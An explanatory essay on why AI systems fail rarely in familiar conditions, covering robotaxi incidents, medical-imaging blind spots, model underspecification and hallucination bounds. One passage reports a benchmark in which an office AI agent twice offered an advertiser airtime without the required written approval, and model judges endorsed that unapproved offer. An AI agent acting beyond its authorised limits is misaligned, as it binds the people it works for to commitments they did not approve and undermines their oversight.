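# Why AI systems still fail, rarely, in thoroughly familiar conditions

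## What a familiar context, an episode and a rare failure are

A rare failure in a familiar context is an error that an AI system makes on a case that looks like thousands it has handled correctly. Driverless taxis, chatbots and the software agents that do office work all make such errors. These errors are hard to reason about because a long good record on the same kind of case seems to rule them out. There are four main explanations. The situation may have been rarer than it looked. The system may still get a common input wrong after training. Somebody may have changed the software. Finally, the system chooses its actions partly by chance and may have chosen badly this time.

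### Two ordinary cases

In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding back to San Francisco on Highway 101 in a car run by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities. He recounts in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that about five minutes into the ride, the car drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up, and police followed it. Waymo's cars had already driven extensively in the region. The company reports 82.4 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) shows that the trouble was not limited to Slade's ride, since the company linked the state's order that November to recent encounters with construction zones on the same highway.

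The office case comes from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which placed AI agents in a simulated company for one working day, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by language models. In one task the agent is programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has routine work to do, such as updating the listings, passing on the new schedule and keeping the newsroom informed. The show's advertiser will want a replacement slot, but the agent may not offer one until the sales manager has agreed in writing, a rule it could have learned from the contract in its files. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the strongest agent in the study, did this workday three times. It passed every check once. In the other two runs it offered the advertiser airtime without approval, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer,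 but the email had already arrived.

Different sources set different thresholds for what counts as a failure. Waymo publishes rates for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself, and crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. It counts these crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes a human driver who runs into the back of a Waymo and gets hurt. It doesn't include a Waymo that drives through a row of cones without hitting anyone. Barres and colleagues count much smaller errors as failures. Each of their tasks lists things the agent must do or must not do, and the agent fails the day if it gets any one of them wrong.

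The written list matters. Barres and colleagues also asked five models to judge workdays without it, and the models approved of the agent's work in all 30 readings of the two failed advertiser days. In 19 of those readings, the model described the unapproved offer and endorsed it.

### Episodes, rates and operating conditions

An episode is one complete use of a system, such as a ride, a conversation or an assigned task. The per-episode failure rate is the share of episodes that end in a defined failure, averaged over users, conditions and a period.

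Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the idea a precise form for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as camera images into kinds. They start from the operational profile, a probability distribution over inputs that describes how people will actually use the software. The failure rate λ is the chance that the classifier gets an input wrong when someone draws that input at random from the profile:

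λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the probability density of input x under the profile, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The integral is the share of real use that falls on inputs the classifier gets wrong. The same classifier can therefore have different failure rates in two places if their profiles differ.

The definition also treats successive inputs as independent. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are not independent, which is a good reason to count whole rides rather than frames. Even rides are not fully independent, since a hundred cars can meet the same badly marked road closure on the same night.

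Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles through June 2026, and 0.01 with a serious injury or death. If every ride were five miles long and the cars drove nowhere between rides, the first rate would mean an injury crash in about one ride in 300,000. "Rare" here refers to rates of roughly that size. The injury-crash rate varies by city, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

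Office agents fail far too often for their failures to count as rare. Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of its workdays, and even that figure does not estimate performance on office work in general, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had already failed. Their results are much more useful for understanding how failures arise in routine work than for estimating how often they do.

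It also matters whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. When the agent is an assistant, a reviewer can catch a bad draft, so the episode still ends well.

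Operating conditions are the places, weather, tasks and users for which the deployer says the system is fit. Vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which covers geography, environment, time of day and road features. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then hands over to a human or brings itself to a state of minimum risk. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions. California's order imposed a narrowing of this kind by excluding freeways.

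Residual risk is the danger left after all safeguards and repairs. The term comes from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk management. lmodel's *Class: ResidualRisk*, an online rendering of the US government's AI risk framework, adds that documenting this risk lets end users know what harm the product may still do them.

### Who judges that a situation is familiar

A familiar context is a set of conditions that the system has met many times, in training or in service, and normally handles well. "In-distribution" is a narrower, statistical term for an input that comes from the same mix of inputs as the training or test data, or at least one that nobody can tell apart from them. An in-distribution input can still be rare, such as an odd lane closure that appears once in a million miles of training data.

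Either a person or a piece of software has to judge whether a case is familiar, and both can rely on the wrong features. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) formalises how people do this as a "human generalization function", which describes how strongly a person believes that a model will get one question right after seeing its answer to another. In one of the paper's examples, a model beats its rival on every question but does worse in use because people misjudge which questions to give it. A passenger who has had forty smooth rides makes the same kind of inference about the next one from what a passenger notices, such as the route, the weather and the traffic.

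Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that software detectors have a similar weakness. One common family of detectors measures how far an input's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training data. Another measures how uncertain the network is between its possible labels. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much as it did cats, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty-based detectors miss inputs that the network misclassifies with confidence, and they raise false alarms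 over ordinary inputs that are ambiguous. These experiments concern image classifiers and new kinds of object, and a car with several sensors has more information to use. The problem should still arise wherever a detector relies on features that a network learned for a different task.

Whether a difference is easy to see does not determine whether it is harmful. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard toy problem in which a simulated cart must keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity were easy to see, but a controller built for the old gravity performed as well as before. A steady sideways force made it perform worse, and stronger forces caused larger drops. As an example of a harmful difference that is invisible, the paper suggests a pendulum that hangs unseen above the pole and sometimes hits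 it.

Their framework separates novelty in the world, novelty in what the sensors deliver, and novelty that the system registers. Novelty is open when all three are present. Hidden novelty is a difference in the world that either never reaches the sensors or reaches them without the system registering it. A closure on Highway 101 could be hidden novelty, even with the cones in plain view of the passenger, if the software treated the road as open. The closure could also involve no novelty, if the fleet had driven past many like it and this car got one wrong.

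### Situation, version and chance

To distinguish these possibilities, let F(x, v, z) be 1 if an episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

- x is the situation, meaning the road or the request, the people involved, and whatever the sensors or files deliver of all this.
- v is the software version, which includes the model, its settings and the programs around it.
- z is chance in the system's own behaviour, such as the random draws by which a language model picks its next word.

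The published failure rate is then an average over all three:

r = E[F(x, v, z)]

The average covers the situations that came up in the period, the versions in service and the chance draws. Dong and colleagues' formula is the special case in which the version stays fixed and there are no chance draws.

Suppose a service reports ten failures in a million episodes. The same rate could arise in four ways. First, the input x may have been rare in ten episodes, each containing a strange situation that looked ordinary to a passenger but that the system always gets wrong. Second, the ten inputs may have been ordinary, but the learned function, the mapping from inputs to actions that training produced, is wrong at ten points scattered among common cases. Third, the version v may have changed, with a faulty version running for a single day and failing in one in a thousand of its 10,000 episodes, while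 every other version made no errors. Fourth, every episode may have carried the same 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad random draw z, and ten draws were bad. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

The boundary between x and z depends on how fully one describes the situation. If x held only the sensor data and two rides with identical data ended differently, the difference would look like chance, even if an unseen pendulum had caused it. So x has to include the state of the world as well as the sensors' record of it. Ambiguous instructions also belong in x. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer for a user, treats ambiguity in the task as a source of unreliability separate from randomness in carrying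 it out.

The causes can also combine, and two probably did in the advertiser task. The model and the assignment were the same on all three days, so chance is the natural explanation for why one day went well and two did not. (The simulated colleagues choose most of their own words, so x will have varied a little as well.) But chance does not explain why success was so unlikely. Barres and colleagues found that, across all the agents in the study, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 69.7% of those that depend on the agent's relationship to other people. That looks like a weakness in what the models learned, which shows on some days and not others by chance. This is also why researchers who repeat each task report how often an agent succeeds on every attempt, a measure written pass^k. Slade's ride cannot be classified this way from his account as a passenger, because it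 does not establish which software version the car was running or what data the sensors delivered.

### Open novelty and deliberate attack

Open novelty and hidden novelty are related problems that need separate treatment. A robotaxi's first week in a new city is open novelty, and so is an agent's first attempt at an unfamiliar kind of task. The operator knows that the system's past record may not carry over and can test first, add supervision or exclude the new case from the operating conditions. When the novelty is hidden, nobody has a reason to take these steps, because the past record seems to apply.

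In a deliberate attack, somebody chooses x to make the system fail. The operational profile then no longer predicts what the system will encounter, because a weakness that ordinary traffic would expose once in ten million rides can appear on every ride an attacker arranges. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements and cover only natural variation and incidental faults.

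## First explanation: the situation was rarer than it looked

In this explanation, the cause is the situation, x. In Slade's case, the software may never have encountered that closure with the cones in that position and in that light and traffic. A long, good record then covers mostly common situations and leaves out many rare ones, because there are too many rare situations for any record to include.

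### How ordinary conditions combine

The engineer Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made this case in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. In his summary of it, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argues that developers may never make the cars acceptably safe by test-driving them and fixing each failure, because the real world may hold too many rare dangerous events. The "heavy tail", or long tail, is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a significant share of use.

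A situation can be rare even when everything in it is familiar. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person standing with one hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined.

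Some invented figures show how quickly such combinations multiply. Suppose that 40 conditions matter to a driving system, such as wet paint, a double-parked truck or a low sun, and that each is present on one ride in 20, independently of the others. Any particular set of five then occurs together about once in 3.2 million rides (20 to the fifth power). Yet about 5% of rides involve at least five of the 40 at once, and passengers on those rides notice only ordinary things. Real conditions are not independent, since rain brings spray, wet paint and umbrellas together, so some sets are much more common than this and others much rarer.

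An online forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, applies similar reasoning to the system's internal parts. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in a way that causes trouble, the post counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem can occur. That figure counts each set of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, still far more than engineers could examine one at a time.

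One commenter objected that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely, and thought that a car that is safe on 99% of its trips fails in ways more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Another commenter accepted the example but argued that engineers whose cars still fail so simply have not yet started on the long tail. Both could be right about different stages of development, since simple errors may dominate until engineers remove them, leaving rare combinations to cause most failures. We cannot tell which stage a given fleet has reached by counting possible combinations.

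Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the road. His team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it on rain or construction zones. The definition is sensible, since the software can learn only from the data it gets. But Koopman also holds that, unless the equipment is defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. If so, no error could count against the explanation, and errors on common, well-covered inputs (the second explanation) could not exist. The explanation is testable only if somebody measures how well the training data covered a situation separately from whether the system failed in it.

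### Estimating what a record leaves out

Two fleets with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how much testing improves them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. Koopman suggests, with a question mark, that the real world has a heavy tail of rare surprises, as in the second case.

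There is a statistical method that bears on this question. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The quantity they wanted is now known as the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of thing that have not yet appeared in a sample. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

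missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of episodes and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) puts the same definition in words, as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

Suppose n + 1 episodes come in random order. The last one is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among all n + 1. Every episode is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is of a new kind equals the expected share of episodes whose kind appears once. That share is nearly the same among the first n episodes, so we can use it to estimate the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind.

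Suppose a robotaxi company sorts 1,000,000 rides into kinds and finds 2,000 kinds that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next ride is of a new kind is 2,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.2%. A service that gives 500,000 rides a week would have about 1,000 such rides each week. The estimate is fairly precise at this scale. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error at no more than 0.6179/n, or a typical error of about 0.08 percentage points for a million rides.

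The same estimate separates Koopman's two cases. A billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises in either one. With 100 kinds of surprise, practically all of them have recurred by then, so N₁ is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises are the only one of their kind so far, which implies a new kind every 1.01 million miles. That is exactly the interval Koopman gives for the fleet after its repairs. Engineers who want to know how heavy their tail is can therefore start by checking how often their surprises repeat. (Whether a growing fleet eventually exhausts the tail is a question about repairs, and a later section takes it up.)

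The estimate depends heavily on how the company defines a kind. If it records only the city and the weather, it will soon have seen every kind and the estimate will fall to zero. If it records the position of every parked car, each ride is its own kind and the estimate is 100%. A useful definition would separate situations that call for different behavior, but engineers do not know all of those in advance. The method also assumes that the next rides come from the same mix of situations as past rides, which stops being true when a service opens in a new city or the first winter storm arrives.

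A ride of an unseen kind can still go well. If the software handles 99% of the new kinds, the 1,000 weekly rides produce ten failures. But a single earlier encounter may be too little to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore adapts the estimate by replacing "never seen" with a threshold for how many examples of each kind a system needs before its record on that kind is informative.

### How a sensor loses one object

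Some rare situations escape a person's notice because what is rare about them happens inside a sensor.

A camera pixel collects light during a short exposure and has a maximum reading. When the sun is low and in front of the car, the pixels around the sun reach that maximum, and the camera can't record objects in that part of the view. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on the glass in front of it, which adds light to the rest of the picture. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat sends 20 units of light to the camera and the road behind it sends 30. If glare adds 200 units to both, the readings become 220 and 230. The difference is still 10 units, but random noise grows with the total light and can now hide it. A shorter exposure restores detail in the bright areas but makes the shaded ones darker and noisier.

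Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their echoes. Droplets in fog, or in the spray behind a truck, reflect part of the pulse back early, which can look like an object close to the car. The droplets also weaken the light on its way out and back. In fog that removes 3% of the light per meter, an echo from 50 meters away is about 5% as strong as it would be in clear air. A reflective road sign at that distance may still register while a person in dark clothes falls below the detection threshold.

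Radar penetrates fog much better, but its waves bounce off metal. A signal can travel from the car to a guardrail, on to a truck and back, and the radar then registers a second, nonexistent truck somewhere beyond the rail. Engineers write filters to discard these false detections, but a filter strict enough to remove most of them will sometimes remove a real object.

Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it only dims and softens one patch of the picture rather than showing up as a spot.

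In all of these cases, most of the picture can stay intact. In a camera with about 2 million pixels and a 120-degree view, a person 60 meters away occupies roughly 200 pixels, or 0.01% of the image. If glare or dirt obscures that patch, someone who looks at the picture afterwards sees a normal street with a slightly washed-out area. The passenger is even less likely to notice, since the side window can be clean when the lens on the roof is not.

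Perception software can fail even when the picture is good. Koopman's slides show it missing a person who stood in front of a dark vehicle and another who stood next to a light pole. A human viewer easily separates the person from the pole, but the software had apparently learned features that the pole disrupted. Koopman also reports that blur, defocus and haze significantly impaired a neural network. These examples date from 2018, and newer networks are much better, but glare and fog still degrade the images they receive. Combining several kinds of sensor helps most when a condition affects only one of them, so it helps less in fog, which weakens both cameras and lidar.

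### Glare and floodwater on public roads

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a possible case of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes the car while a human driver remains responsible for it. When Tesla dropped radar in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 based on four crashes. By March 2026 it was examining nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected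 it.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for a recall, according to TTNews. NHTSA's opening summary, published under the same title, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. Tesla began updating the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognize and requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). In the most recent step on file, NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

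The first explanation only partly fits these crashes. NHTSA's letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving, so the weather alone was not rare. The rare element would have to be a coincidence, such as glare strong enough to hide a vehicle just when that vehicle mattered and the driver was not ready to take over. The letter partly supports this reading. It excludes conditions that a car can compensate for, using wipers in ordinary rain, headlights in darkness and a change of exposure in some bright light, and it adds that the drivers may not have known anything was wrong. But nobody can yet say how often FSD drives through glare without trouble. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

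Waymo's flood recall involved a different weakness. On April 20, 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the event in that Texas city. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) sets out. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with driverless capability, since every one of them ran software with the same flaw. On the day of the incident Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, and in May it was still developing a permanent remedy. (It issued another recall over freeway construction zones, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).)

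In San Antonio the sensors worked and the system registered the water, so it was not what Boult and colleagues call hidden novelty. The software lacked the right response to deep water on a faster road. The defect report mentions only higher-speed roads, so this looks like one of Koopman's combinations, in which the car can handle each element but has no adequate behavior for the two together. Flooding can also affect a whole fleet at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, and that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). A city may have few such days in a year, but on those days a large share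 of rides encounter the rare condition.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Evidence from medicine is older, and it is more exact because researchers can go back to the images and relabel them. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and a model can do badly on one of them while its average score stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this common defect in medical data "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

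The study's clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The study measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is again guessing. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on patients without them. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the model had evidently learned to rely partly on the tube. Patients without a drain have not been treated yet, so their lives may depend on the diagnosis.

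A second test used a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of them overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the narrow neck of the thigh bone. These made up 81 of the 643 fractures (13%) but about seven of the twelve or so that the model missed.

These groups are too large to count as a long tail. One pneumothorax case in five had no drain, and any team that had thought to label drains would have found the problem quickly. But the study shows that a good average can hide a consistently weak group when nobody has recorded the feature that defines it. The same could happen with a group that makes up one case in 100,000, which would be much harder to find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find hidden groups automatically, using a program that clustered images by the model's internal features. This worked reasonably well on the chest X-rays, where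 84% of images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a collection of limb X-rays, it did not separate the groups meaningfully.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the failures that matter in the clinic do not always follow recorded information such as age, sex or hospital. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for groups in the images themselves. They trained models on X-rays from one collection, tested them on that collection and three others, and grouped the test images by how much of the signal lay in coarse shapes or fine detail. The models' scores varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and the same mix of healthy and sick patients, in some cases almost twice as much. The models often did much worse on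 the most unusual images, though occasionally they did better. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the gaps, so a radiologist would have had little reason to treat these images as a separate kind.

### Why detectors of unusual inputs miss these cases

One remedy is software that recognizes an unusual situation and then slows the car, declines the task or calls for help. Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs showed one way such software fails, and the cases above show others.

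Training removes some of the evidence that an image is unusual. A network that learns to find pneumothorax on images from many machines also learns to ignore differences between the machines, such as sharpness and noise, because these have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Halimi and colleagues point out that the network's internal features then suppress the irregularities that cause some failures. Detectors that rely on those features are good at spotting stark outliers, but they struggle with subtle changes in how a machine took the image, because little trace of those changes remains.

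A detector that measures distance from the training data may miss an unusual combination of familiar parts. A hand-held stop sign, for example, consists of parts that are each close to thousands of training examples. A detector that judges the whole image may miss a small change. Changing 200 pixels out of 2 million may barely move its score, even if those pixels were the only evidence of a person.

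A system can also be confident when it should not be. Koopman says that getting a system to call a remote human assistant when it needs help is a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases. Tesla's warning software had the narrower task of detecting when the car's cameras could not see, and NHTSA is concerned that it failed to do this in ordinary glare and dust.

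When dangerous situations are rare, even a fairly good detector raises far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one ride in 100,000 contains a dangerous situation of an unseen kind, and a detector catches 90% of these while raising a false alarm on 1% of normal rides. In a million rides, it catches nine of the ten dangerous situations and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If the car stops or calls an assistant every time, the operator handles more than 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and a car that stops needlessly in traffic is itself a hazard. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce the alarms, but the detector will then start to miss dangerous situations, beginning with those that look most ordinary.

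## Second explanation: trained models also err on common inputs

A model can also fail in common situations. The input x is ordinary and the software version v has not changed, but the trained function gives the wrong output for x.

### What training on an average leaves behind

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its average error over a large set of examples is as low as they can get it. The quantity they minimise is

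R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input from the training distribution, Y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between Y and the model's output f(X). They then test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source but played no part in training. Both steps measure an average. A model with 99.9% accuracy gets one input in 1,000 wrong, and its score is the same wherever those inputs lie.

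Common inputs can produce a large share of a model's failures because there are so many of them, even though models tend to err more often on unusual inputs, where they had fewer examples to learn from. Suppose that 900,000 of a million rides are ordinary and one in 2,000 of these fails, while the other 100,000 are unusual and fail ten times as often. The ordinary rides then produce 450 failures and the unusual ones 500.

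Small pockets of error are also hard to remove. Suppose a model mishandles scattered ordinary inputs that together make up one in a million of those it receives. Fixing all of them would raise its average accuracy by only a millionth, so they have almost no influence on training, and a held-out test of 10,000 examples has only a 1% chance of containing even one. Unlike Koopman's rare surprises, these inputs involve nothing unusual about the road or the request. Another model trained on the same data might handle them all and fail on different inputs.

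### Why the data do not settle which function is learned

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Training compares models only by their average error, so when several tie, accidents such as the random numbers it starts with determine which one it returns. The held-out test can't reveal the difference between them, because it also measures only average error.

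Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic about 30% of the population is ill at once under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second.

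In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, using the same data and settings but a different random seed for each. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not predict its score on the pixelated ones.

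Pixelated pictures are not a familiar context, so their result on ordinary images matters more here. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of those images. When two copies differ, at least one must be wrong, so on average at least 8 of each copy's 24 percentage points of error fell on images that another copy labelled differently. At least a third of a typical copy's errors therefore depended on its seed.

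D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with language. They made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and tested how well they identified which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Sentences about doctors and nurses are common, but the standard score did not show that the versions would treat them differently.

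This fault differs from the reliance on chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. Drains were correlated with the diagnosis in the training images, so any model trained on those images could improve its accuracy by relying on them. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if such correlations were the only cause of defects, identically trained models would share the same defects.

These models are small and old by today's standards. Retrained copies of a larger image classifier in the same study still disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary images, so scale appeared to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Retraining a frontier language model 50 times would be extremely expensive, and more recent tests instead keep the model fixed and vary the question.

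### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of this type, with 544 questions from Google researchers that people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

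Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 basic skills, using absurd mistakes by new models that people had shared on social media, along with other examples. They then wrote new questions for each skill. In May and June 2026 they tested the questions on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept a question only if at least one of them got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look shocking. At least three of four human raters answered each of the original questions in the final set correctly, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

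Each original question is grouped with three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, giving 136 families of four. To pass a family under the strict measure, a model must answer all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every family when given four tries. Under the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, and Faisal reports that it got 97.8% right on a single try. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of the families.

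Astra's two scores also indicate how its errors are spread. If it had the same 2.2% chance of a mistake on every answer, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so for 92.4% of the families, so its errors must cluster in a fairly small number of them. This fits a learned function with weak spots better than it fits slips that strike every question alike. Chance still plays a part, because a model that solves a family within four tries and then fails the strict test has given both right and wrong answers to the same question. (Repeated runs of agents, which a later section covers, show this more clearly.)

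Mistakes of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Because 58% of the exam's questions include an image, the concentration of errors in visual perception is smaller than the 73% alone suggests.

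Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that all five screening models answered correctly every time, so these percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Suppose they had kept one question in 50, and that Astra would have answered all the others correctly. Its error rate on everything they wrote would then be about 0.04%, rather than 2.2%. One wrong answer out of 20 was enough for a question to qualify, so some questions probably got in because of a single unlucky answer, and models would tend to do better on those when tested again. Astra and the other new models were not on the screening panel, so the questions were not selected for their particular mistakes, although the new models may share weaknesses with their predecessors.

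None of this affects the gap between one try and 16, since both figures come from the same questions. But easy questions are not necessarily common. Few people ever ask for the color of the third letter of each word on a sign, and a defender of the first explanation could call that request a rare combination of familiar parts. The exam shows that models can err on problems people find easy, but it is weaker evidence about the requests that a service receives thousands of times a day.

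### A floor for facts that appear once

Language models also produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, for which there is a mathematical lower bound. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument concerns base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet trained further to be assistants. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that its training data never mentioned. By the Good-Turing estimate from the previous section, if 20% of the birthday statements in the data concern people whose birthdays appear just once, then about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A base model that imitates the text well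 will state birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. It may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once.

Under simplifying assumptions, including training data with no errors, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.
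- w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays.
- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies in one particular respect.

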